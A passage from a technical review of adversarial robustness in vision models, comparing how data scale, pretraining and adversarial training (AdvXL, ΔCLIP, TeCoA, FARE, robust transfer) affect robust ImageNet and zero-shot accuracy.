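The best evidence in the table that more data helps is the comparison between the two shorter ViT-H/14 runs. They used similar amounts of computation, 5.7 and 6.3 units, but the run on ImageNet-21K reached 60.5% and the run on ImageNet-1K only 54.8%. The ImageNet-21K run used three times as many training images, each smaller and less strongly attacked. A run on ImageNet-1K could also have used smaller, less strongly attacked images, so the larger dataset doesn't explain all of the 5.7-point difference. It probably explains a good part of it, though, given the diminishing returns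 on ImageNet-1K.

### Other differences behind the record

The billion-weight record model, ViT-g/14, used 63.4 units of computation, about 15 times as much as Swin-L, the transformer that held the previous record with ImageNet-1K alone. Extra computation on ImageNet-1K doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since ViT-H/14 used more there than Swin-L did and its robust accuracy stayed below 55%. However, nobody has trained a model on ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K with the full computation budget of the record run.

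ViT-g/14 is also larger, with about five times as many weights as Swin-L. The smaller ViT-H/14, trained in the same three stages, reached 69.8%, so the increase in size from ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14 added at most about a percentage point. Wang and colleagues list ViT-H/14 at 304 million weights, but *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), a later paper that reused the model, gives 632 million.

The text encoder was trained alongside an image encoder on clean web images before AdvXL froze it, so its vectors already reflect which captions describe similar-looking things. This knowledge from outside the adversarial training makes the vectors a richer target, which may account for part of the gain from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B.

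Part of AdvXL's lead over Swin-L may come from image size. The AdvXL record models used 336-pixel images, whereas Swin-L was trained at 224 pixels. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels. Testing it at 336 pixels raised its robust accuracy from 57.7% to 59.4% with no further training. If Swin-L gained as much from larger images, AdvXL's lead would shrink from 11.4 points to about 9.7.

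Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that the network had not met in training, which limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value. Under a limit on the sum of squared changes (ℓ₂), AdvXL's ViT-g/14 scored 70.4%, against 56.2% for the ConvNeXt-L at 336 pixels. Under a limit on the sum of absolute changes (ℓ₁), the scores were 46.7% and 33.8%. Image size matters much more under these limits than under a per-pixel limit, because the attacker has to spread a fixed total change over more pixels. Going from 224 to 336 pixels raised the ConvNeXt-L's score from 47.0% to 56.2% under ℓ₂ and from 22.2% to 33.8% under ℓ₁. Both networks used 336 pixels, so the comparison is fair, but using the ConvNeXt-L's scores at 224 pixels would make AdvXL's advantage look about twice as large.

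A network's design affects how much it gains from scale. On ImageNet-1K, a base-sized ConvNeXt was 1.2 points more robust than ViT-B/16. After both designs moved to the large size and added LAION-400M, the ViT gained 9.2 points to reach 62.2%, while the ConvNeXt gained 4.3 to reach 58.5%. Wang and colleagues chose ViTs for this reason, so the record reflects a design that responds well to scale. The training recipe may also have favoured ViTs. Swin transformers could not use it without changes, because a 112-pixel image leaves them with a final grid smaller than the window they process.

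AdvXL still leads by roughly 8 or 9 points after allowances for image size and the last increase in model size. Wang and colleagues have released the weights and test scripts for both record models. It is still unclear how much of that lead is due to more images, how much to longer training and how much to captions.

### Training CLIP adversarially from the start

A full CLIP model can classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. It turns each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a fox" and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. An ordinary CLIP does this well on clean images but fails on attacked ones. In tests at a radius of 4/255, OpenAI's model scored 0% on every dataset.

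Most attempts to fix this briefly fine-tune the image encoder of a pretrained CLIP on attacked ImageNet images. TeCoA, by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, trains the encoder to match each attacked image with the text for its correct class. FARE, by Christian Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels and keeps the encoder's output for attacked images close to the original CLIP's output. Both methods apply adversarial fine-tuning after standard pretraining on hundreds of millions of images, so they are a natural comparison for adversarial pretraining at the same scale.

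Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Double Visual Defense*. Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie had worked on AdvXL, and two co-authors had worked on the CIFAR-10 scaling laws. They trained a CLIP image encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the first step. Training used 5.12 billion image samples from DataComp-1B at 112 pixels, then 512 million at 224 and 128 million at 336, while the number of PGD steps in the attack rose from two to four. They again used a text encoder that had been trained normally and then frozen. The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

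The table below gives clean and robust zero-shot accuracy for ΔCLIP, the TeCoA and FARE models tuned at 4/255, and OpenAI's original CLIP. The attack was run on 1,000 images per dataset and combines two 100-step versions of PGD from AutoAttack, so these scores are not directly comparable with AdvXL's 71.0%.

| Test set | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 76.6% / 0% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
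| ObjectNet (household objects) | 71.7% / 0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% / 0% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| Flowers | 78.2% / 0% | 38.4% / 12.4% | 58.0% / 12.2% | 77.0% / 66.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4% / 0% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

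On ImageNet-1K, ΔCLIP is 17.5 points more robust than TeCoA, although TeCoA, unlike ΔCLIP, trained on labelled ImageNet images. Its lead is much larger on most other datasets. The tuned models also lost a lot of clean accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet, and TeCoA's fell by more than half on cars and flowers. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief tuning on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to it. ΔCLIP does not lead on satellite images, where all three robust models do badly and FARE is the best under attack.

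These differences are too large for any one detail to explain, but the models differ in many ways. ΔCLIP uses the larger H/14 design and 336-pixel images, while the TeCoA and FARE models use L/14 and 224 pixels. Its last training stage used a radius of 8/255, twice the radius in the test. Half of its captions were synthetic, and its training added a captioning loss. Its clean pretraining images were also different, which matters for some datasets. An ordinary CLIP trained on LAION-400M reaches 89.6% clean accuracy on Stanford Cars, about ten points above OpenAI's model, so some of ΔCLIP's accuracy on cars probably comes from web images in general. A standard H/14 CLIP trained on DataComp-1B and then tuned adversarially would have been a much closer control.

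The choice of tuning images explains at least part of the gap. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tuning short but replaced ImageNet with one million image–caption pairs from LAION-400M and used CLIP's own loss. Their method outperformed the usual ImageNet-based tuning across 14 datasets, with slightly fewer images than ImageNet-1K has. Adding more web pairs steadily improved the results. An already trained CLIP can therefore gain more robustness than the TeCoA and FARE results suggest, without training on billions of attacked images. But the steady improvement supports the idea that adversarial training benefits from a larger and more varied set of images, even when the model was already pretrained on 400 million clean ones.

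*Double Visual Defense* also tested whether adversarial training late in the process can replace adversarial pretraining. Wang and colleagues used ΔCLIP as the image encoder in LLaVA, a system that normally combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Training the whole system on attacked images raised its accuracy on the question-answering test VQAv2 from 41.1% to 52.4% at a radius of 8/255. Training collapsed when they used an ordinary CLIP encoder instead.

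*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports the same failure. Adversarial training of LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images, whereas starting from a robust encoder made it more robust. But this is a harder test than fine-tuning an image classifier. *Double Visual Defense* trained the image encoder at one twentieth of the normal learning rate, and Malik and colleagues adapted mainly the language model and its connection to the encoder. An encoder that hardly changes can't become robust, so the result is little evidence of what fifty epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning could achieve.

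### Captions, synthetic images and later runs

Malik and colleagues also investigated what makes AdvXL's encoders useful. They took several robust encoders, trained a single linear layer to convert each one's output into CLIP's image vectors, and measured zero-shot accuracy under a weak attack of 1/255. The two AdvXL encoders kept much of CLIP's zero-shot ability across datasets, while encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, including a ConvNeXt-L, did clearly worse. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining on images and text together matters more than scaling up training on images alone.

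The comparison can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of scale. The AdvXL encoders were trained with captions, but they were also larger than the others and had seen about a thousand times as many distinct images. None of the image-only encoders in the test was trained on a web-scale collection. Separating the two effects would require an encoder trained adversarially on a billion images without captions.

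Runs of this size remain rare. ΔCLIP matched AdvXL's 5.12 billion first-stage images in 2025, but in June 2026 Malik and colleagues still used the AdvXL models from January 2024 as their examples of large-scale robust encoders.

The closest competing result on ImageNet is 71.54% under AutoAttack, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They credit synthetic images and larger models. They also had to deal with an oscillating training loss that led to overfitting, so adding images did not solve that problem on its own. Their score is half a point above AdvXL's, which is less than the sampling error on 5,000 images. The result suggests that robust accuracy above 70% does not require captioned web photographs, though image generators are usually trained on a large collection of real images first.

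## The case that a larger standard corpus adds little

Few developers have the compute to generate adversarial examples for a billion images during pretraining. Most start from public weights trained on clean images and have to choose between smaller and larger pretraining datasets. Several studies suggest that this choice hardly matters. On this view, standard pretraining helps adversarial training by giving the network a good starting point, and ImageNet-1K is already large enough to provide one.

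### The same images, used twice

The main evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who wanted to make better use of ImageNet-1K without adding images. Their six networks have 22 to 29 million weights and use three designs. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network that shrinks the image step by step, and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S cuts the image into patches, as a transformer does, but processes them with convolutions. Each design comes in two versions, one with its usual first layer, which cuts up the image in a single step, and one with a "convolutional stem", which does this gradually through several small layers.

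The first two columns of the table show robust accuracy at 4/255 after 50 epochs of training with a two-step attack, starting from random weights or from a standard ImageNet-1K model. The third column adds heavy data augmentation to the pretrained runs, and the fourth also extends them to 300 epochs.

| Network | Random weights | Standard ImageNet-1K weights | With heavy augmentation | With 300 epochs |
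|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Starting from standard pretrained weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points and clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points, without adding any images. The two ConvNeXt-T networks gained least. The ViTs and isotropic ConvNeXts, which are harder to train, gained most, as expected if pretrained weights mainly make optimisation easier.

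Singh and colleagues then replaced the ImageNet-1K weights with weights from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network and length of adversarial training | Clean, 1K weights | Clean, 21K weights | Robust, 1K weights | Robust, 21K weights | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs | 71.0% | 71.6% | 46.5% | 46.7% | +0.2 |
| ViT-B, 50 epochs | 73.3% | 73.5% | 50.0% | 49.6% | −0.4 |
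| ConvNeXt-T, 300 epochs | 72.4% | 72.2% | 48.6% | 48.3% | −0.3 |

Each score comes from one training run and 5,000 test images. If two networks' results differ on a tenth of those images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.45 points. The test could miss a real gain of half a point, but it is unlikely to miss one as large as the gain from using ImageNet-1K weights at all.

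The extra images may help more when the network trains on attacked versions of them. In the AdvXL experiments, switching adversarial pretraining from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K raised a larger transformer's score by 1.1 points, even with the same amount of training.

### Why the starting point matters

Adversarial training on ImageNet is a hard optimisation problem, and some runs fail completely. Singh and colleagues argue that a network with a low loss on clean images gets through the early stages more easily. Its loss on attacked images is still high at first. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* reports that a standard ResNet-50 classifies only 0.13% of ImageNet images correctly under PGD at 2/255. But the network already has features that separate the classes on clean images, and making those features robust is presumably easier than learning new ones from attacked images alone.

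Pretraining on a collection larger than ImageNet-1K can improve clean accuracy only a little. A network with random weights would classify about one ImageNet image in 1,000 correctly. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports 83.8% clean accuracy for a ConvNeXt-B trained normally on ImageNet-1K and 85.8% for one pretrained on ImageNet-21K. If pretraining helps by lowering clean loss, ImageNet-1K already provides nearly all of that reduction.

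Pretrained weights also make heavy augmentation usable in short runs. Singh and colleagues combined several augmentation methods common in standard training. RandAugment distorts images at random, MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle. These methods make an already difficult training problem harder. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that the usual recipe with strong augmentation worked well for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but poorly for XCiT-S, a transformer.

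When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights, training failed. With pretrained weights, heavy augmentation worked from the first epoch and added about 5 points to both ConvNeXt-T networks. For the plain ConvNeXt-T, pretrained weights and heavy augmentation together added 9.4 points in the same 50 epochs. The other designs gained almost nothing from the augmentation at first, but improved by 3.8 to 5.7 points when training continued to 300 epochs.

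Heavy augmentation may also help explain why ImageNet-21K added so little. It gives the network more varied images to learn from, which is also the main reason to use a larger collection. All three ImageNet-21K comparisons used heavy augmentation, so they don't show whether the larger collection would help more with plain cropping.

### Transformers on small target datasets

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, found a similar pattern on much smaller target datasets. They adversarially trained ViT-B for 40 epochs at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Starting from standard pretrained weights instead of random ones raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. ImageNet-21K weights did slightly worse than ImageNet-1K weights on CIFAR-10. The trend on Imagenette was similar, but less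 precisely measured because the test set has only 500 images.

The gain was so large because the network trained from random weights had barely learned its training set, classifying only about 30% of attacked training images correctly. This is the opposite of the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in convolutional networks.

The 16 points are therefore evidence about transformers as much as about pretraining. With the best recipe in the study, the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet reached 50.0% on CIFAR-10. The Wide ResNet-28-10 in the earlier comparison of baselines, a convolutional network with less than half as many weights, reached 50.8% using CIFAR-10 alone.

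Two other results support the idea that the early epochs are the main difficulty. Without a limit on gradient size, even the pretrained ViT-B finished at 10%, no better than guessing, because its gradients exploded at the start of training. ConViT-S, a transformer with some convolution-like behaviour, reached 30.6% from pretrained weights with the normal procedure. When Mo and colleagues weakened the attack during the early epochs by randomly blocking part of its gradient, the same network reached 48.7% without any new images.

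### What ten epochs of fine-tuning show

*A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* provides evidence on both sides. It takes a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and adds ten epochs of adversarial training. The learning rate starts low, rises, and then falls quickly so that the network has little time to overfit.

This gave 51.7% robust accuracy under PGD-20, 5.9 points above the original network of Mądry and colleagues, with less than a tenth as much adversarial training time and no extra images. However, the early-stopped network of the same design that Rice and colleagues trained from scratch reached 56.8% under PGD, so starting from a standard model greatly shortened adversarial training but did not produce the most robust network.

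A second network had 500,000 additional images in its clean pretraining and the same ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 alone. Its robust accuracy was 52.8%, 1.1 points higher than the first network's. Carmon and colleagues gained 7.1 points by including 500,000 extra images of the same kind in adversarial training. The two studies used different training methods and attacks, but the difference suggests that extra images improve robustness much more when the network trains on attacked versions of them.

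The ImageNet result supports pretraining on more data. After ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, a standard ResNet-50 reached 43.0% robust accuracy at 2/255, while one pretrained by a semi-supervised method on billion-scale data reached 50.5%. The second network also had higher clean accuracy (74.5% compared with 69.5%), but that explains only part of the gain. Under attack, it kept about 68% of its correct classifications, while the standard network kept about 62%.

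This 7.5-point gain is the strongest evidence here against the view that a larger standard corpus adds little. It comes from a much larger increase in data than the step from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K, so both results could be right. The semi-supervised method may also have helped, apart from the number of images. Fine-tuning lasted only ten epochs, compared with 50 or 300 in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, so the final network probably still depends heavily on its starting weights.

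### Does longer training close the gap?

If pretrained weights mainly speed up adversarial training, a randomly initialized network should catch up when it trains for longer. Singh and colleagues trained their randomly initialized networks for only 50 epochs, so their comparison can't test this. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained a ViT-B on ImageNet from random weights for 300 epochs, and Liu and colleagues did the same with a ConvNeXt-B. The table compares these two networks with the pretrained networks of Singh and colleagues on robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack.

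| Network | Starting weights | Epochs | Attack steps in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Standard ImageNet-1K | 50 | 2 | 50.0% |
| ViT-B | Random | 300 | 2 | 53.5% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Standard ImageNet-1K | 250 | 2 | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Standard ImageNet-1K | 50 | 2 | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Random | 300 | 3 | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Standard ImageNet-1K | 250 | 3 | 56.3% |

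When models with and without pretraining are both trained for a long time, the pretrained ViT-B leads by 1.2 points. But it also has a convolutional stem, which added 2.6 points to ViT-B in the 50-epoch runs, so the stem could explain the whole lead. The pretrained ConvNeXt-B leads by 0.5 points, which is within sampling error. For networks of this size, long training seems to remove most or all of the advantage of pretrained weights.

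Long training also makes heavy augmentation possible without pretraining. Rebuffi and colleagues trained this way from random weights, and Singh and colleagues suggest that it worked because the network was larger and the longer schedule let the learning rate rise more gradually. The practical advantage of pretrained weights is that they save computation. With a two-step attack, 50 epochs take 150 passes through the network per image, whereas 300 epochs take 900. Producing the standard weights takes computation too, but developers can usually download them.

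Liu and colleagues also compared ImageNet-21K weights with random ones. A Swin-B transformer scored 57.3% under AutoAttack when trained from random weights and 57.4% when started from ImageNet-21K weights. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the random start did better, at 60.2% against 59.2%. Each score comes from only 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so neither difference means much. The pretrained network did learn faster, and by epoch 100 its robustness was competitive with that of the network trained from scratch.

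Similarly, Kaiming He and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining saved training time on COCO but did not improve the final clean accuracy. The same pattern could also explain the large gain after ten epochs of fine-tuning, since better starting weights may give a real early lead that shrinks as training continues. Fine-tuning the billion-scale ResNet-50 for 50 or 100 epochs would test this explanation.

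Pretraining on an even larger collection did worse than no pretraining. Liu and colleagues reached 42.8% robust accuracy when they started a ViT-B from CLIP's image encoder, compared with 49.7% from random weights. Training curves suggested that the network had to rebuild its features, which CLIP had learned by matching images to text. The difference is too large to be sampling error, but CLIP changes the training signal as well as the amount of data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also found image–text pretraining promising on small target tasks.

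It is less clear that smaller networks trained from random weights can catch up with pretrained ones, because Singh and colleagues did not train ViT-S or ConvNeXt-T from random weights for 300 epochs. Mo and colleagues found no benefit from training for 80 epochs instead of 40, but they tested this on pretrained networks, not the network that had underfitted. Their result also doesn't carry over to ImageNet, where all six of Singh and colleagues' pretrained networks improved with longer training.

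### Where a larger corpus could still help

Singh and colleagues used ImageNet-21K models that had already had further standard training on ImageNet-1K. This made the comparison fairer in one way, because both starting networks could already classify the 1,000 target classes. But the extra training may have erased some of what the network had learned from the other classes. Starting directly from ImageNet-21K weights would show whether it did, although the new classification layer would then need time to train.

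None of the ImageNet-21K comparisons used a network with more than about 90 million weights, and larger networks might benefit more from the extra data. In the AdvXL experiments, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H did not improve robust accuracy when the networks trained on ImageNet-1K, but added 2.2 points when they trained on ImageNet-21K. Those networks trained on attacked images, so the result may not apply to standard pretraining. It still shows that a test on medium-sized networks can miss a benefit of more data.

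The ImageNet experiments also had 1.28 million labelled target images, so a network could probably learn much of what it needed during adversarial training itself. A developer with a few thousand medical or satellite images depends much more on pretraining. Mo and colleagues found no advantage for ImageNet-21K on two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but both show common objects and animals that ImageNet-1K already covers well.

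*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested models on six tasks with little training data. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best. However, the benchmark counts pretraining on either ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-22K as supervised pretraining, and the networks also differ in design and augmentation. The main result therefore supports supervised pretraining for tasks with little data, but it doesn't show how much the larger dataset contributes.

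### Why a study of 36 models does not settle the matter

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on a much wider range of data, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are altered. On average, ten times as much training data was associated with a success rate 3.16 percentage points lower.

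Much of that difference comes from model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a second formula that separates the two:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion pretraining images would lower the attack success rate by about 13.5 percentage points according to the first estimate, but by only 2.0 points if model size is held fixed. Data quality also seems to matter. DINOv2-G, a large model trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close, but none had a lower rate.

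These results concern a different kind of robustness, to alterations such as random changes in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, blur and noise, and artistic versions of familiar objects. The alterations had no perturbation limit and did not use the model's gradients. A model can classify blurred images or drawings accurately and still misclassify almost every image under PGD or AutoAttack.

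Liu and colleagues found that robustness to changes in the type of image and robustness to small worst-case perturbations can move in opposite directions. Across ten test sets that included corrupted images, sketches and unusual viewpoints, pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised Swin-B's average score from 46.7% to 53.3%. Adversarial training lowered it to 42.0%, although it made the network far more robust to worst-case perturbations. Without adversarial training, ImageNet-21K pretraining made ViT more resistant to AutoAttack but made Swin less resistant.

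Zimmerli and colleagues' 36-model comparison also involved no adversarial fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned three ResNet-50s for three epochs with geometric patterns overlaid on half of the training images. This tested which patterns a network can learn to ignore. It did not test whether more pretraining data helps, because all three networks started from ImageNet weights. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should use gradient-based attacks to test whether their scaling trends hold.

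## What robust ImageNet models pass on to other tasks

With *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) released dozens of networks adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K, so developers who want a robust classifier don't have to run adversarial pretraining themselves. Later studies used such networks to argue that how a starting network was trained matters more than how many images it was trained on. If they are right, a network trained on attacked copies of 1.28 million images is a better starting point than an ordinary network trained on two billion.

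The two claimed benefits of starting from a robust network are higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy on new tasks. Each needs its own evidence, because most studies of clean accuracy don't test the finished network against adversarial attacks.

### Clean accuracy on new tasks

Salman and colleagues trained four ResNet designs on ImageNet-1K, both normally and adversarially. Most of their attacks limited the ℓ₂ norm of the change to an image, with limits from 0.01 to 5. They then adapted the networks to twelve other classification tasks, either by training a new last layer on frozen features or by fine-tuning the whole network. They used no attacks in the fine-tuning or the tests.

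The table gives clean accuracy on seven of the twelve tasks and the average over all twelve. Each figure is for the best design and, for robust networks, the best radius.

| Target task | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Fully tuned, standard | Fully tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
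| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With frozen features, robust networks gained about 5 points on average, but more than half of that came from the two CIFAR tasks. After full fine-tuning, the average gain was less than one point. Robust networks trained under a per-pixel limit followed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. When a ResNet-50's pretraining used a radius of 4/255, its accuracy rose from 78.2% to 93.4% with frozen features, but only from 97.1% to 97.9% with full fine-tuning.

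These gains are surprising because robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet, and among standard networks, higher ImageNet accuracy usually means better transfer. The standard ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 62.8% for the robust one trained at an ℓ₂ radius of 3.

Salman and colleagues explain this by the quality of the features. Adversarial training forces a network to ignore tiny changes that people also ignore, so its features may be closer to the ones people use. For example, an image can be approximately reconstructed from a robust network's features, but not from a standard network's. On this account, robustness and ImageNet accuracy both help transfer, but adversarial training raises robustness and lowers ImageNet accuracy. They tested this with six designs trained at the same radius. ImageNet accuracy then predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy with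 an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for standard networks. They still consider the reason for the better transfer an open question.

The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks. A network that is insensitive to small changes may also be insensitive to the small details that separate one bird species from another, which enlarged CIFAR images don't have. When Salman and colleagues shrank every task's images to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the radius affected all the tasks in much the same way as CIFAR. The large gains on CIFAR are therefore probably a poor guide to tasks with sharp photographs.

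In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the last few layers of standard and robust ResNet-50s on between 100 and 25,600 images from each of six datasets, and repeated the runs with different random samples. The robust networks had higher clean accuracy on all six datasets, and the gain was largest when there were few target images. Among the datasets, the gain was largest on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs.

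Utrera and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely more on shapes and less on textures. Their robust network correctly classified 20.1% of ImageNet images with altered textures, compared with 11.4% for the standard network. But Salman and colleagues found that networks trained on such images to ignore texture transferred less well than adversarially trained ones, so a preference for shapes can't be the whole explanation for how well robust networks transfer.

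Both studies compared two ways of training on the same images, without varying the amount of pretraining data. The practical gain is small for anyone who fine-tunes the whole network on a reasonably large dataset.

### What survives ordinary fine-tuning

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* that standard pretraining can make a classifier easier to attack. They compared ResNet-18s trained from scratch with ones pretrained on ImageNet, using no adversarial training in either case. On a set of pet photographs, pretraining raised clean accuracy from 60.6% to 89.8% but lowered robust accuracy from 40.2% to 15.7%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy hardly changed, while robust accuracy fell from 57.3% to 1.3%.

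The attack was very weak, with a radius of apparently half a pixel level. At four times that radius, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch also fell, to 1.1%, so neither network was robust by the usual standard.

Jiaming Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to non-robust features, patterns that help classify clean images but that an attacker can easily change. They made a single perturbation that fooled the pretrained ImageNet network on most images. The same perturbation fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks had evidently kept some of the ImageNet network's weaknesses.

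Starting from an adversarially trained ImageNet network largely fixed the problem at this tiny radius. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 66.1% on CIFAR-10 and 75.4% on the pet photographs.

Much less robustness carries over at 8/255, and the amount depends on how many weights the fine-tuning changes. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, took a Swin-B transformer adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K at 4/255 and fine-tuned it on clean images. Robust accuracy was 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on Caltech-256 when they updated all the weights, compared with 21.9% and 47.1% when they trained only the last layer.

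Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, report a similar loss, but of robustness to common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. Two ResNet-50s trained to withstand corruptions lost less accuracy to them on ImageNet than a standard ResNet-50 did, but this advantage disappeared after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Object detection was less affected, and a lower learning rate there reduced the accuracy lost to corruptions but also lowered clean performance. These results support the general point that full fine-tuning can erase robustness, but they don't measure how much adversarial robustness it erases, because none of the tests used adversarial attacks.

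### Why a frozen backbone can stay robust

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a condition under which a classifier with a linear last layer is safe from attack. Let g(x) be the features that the backbone computes for an image x, and let W be the weights of the last layer, with one row for each class. The score for class j is then Wⱼg(x). Suppose the network assigns x to class y. For each other class j, let mⱼ be the lead of y over j in score, and let dⱼ be the length of the vector W_y − Wⱼ. No permitted perturbation δ can change the answer as long as every such δ satisfies, for every j,

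$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\frac{m_j}{d_j}$$

The left side is how far the attack moves the features. The right side is how far they can move before class j might win. An attack changes the difference between the scores for classes y and j by the dot product of W_y − Wⱼ and the change in the features. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this dot product to the product of the two vectors' lengths.

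Suppose the winning class scores 10 higher than the only other class, and their rows of weights differ by (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The features can then move by up to 10/5 = 2 before the prediction can change. If no permitted attack moves them by more than 1.5, the lead falls by at most 7.5 and the prediction stays the same. If an attack can move them by 10, the lead could fall by as much as 50.

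A second theorem applies the same idea to the loss. For the usual classification loss, its version for a fixed set of n images is

$$\text{average rise in loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_j\|W_j\|_2\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

The last factor, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score, is the average distance that an attack can move the features. A developer can measure it on unlabelled images from the new task before fine-tuning. The bound does not depend directly on the number of pretraining images, so more images could tighten it only by making the features less sensitive or by allowing a last layer with smaller weights.

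The bound is loose in practice. It allows the loss to rise by about 8.6 for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and given a new last layer for CIFAR-10, but the measured rise was 0.74. Robust accuracy was 42.2%, although only 13.4% of the test images met the condition in the first theorem. An image can therefore fail the condition and still resist attack. The theorems explain how a robust backbone can protect a new classifier, but they don't prove that a classifier built on a sensitive backbone must be vulnerable.

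The sensitivity score also depends on the new images. For a robust ImageNet network, it was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on photographs of landscapes and buildings, and 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. With a frozen backbone and a perturbation radius of only 1/255, robust accuracy was 85.3% on the landscapes and buildings but about 16% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary full fine-tuning raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 38.4%. Freezing the backbone preserves robustness only if its features are already stable on images like the new task's.

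### Robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning

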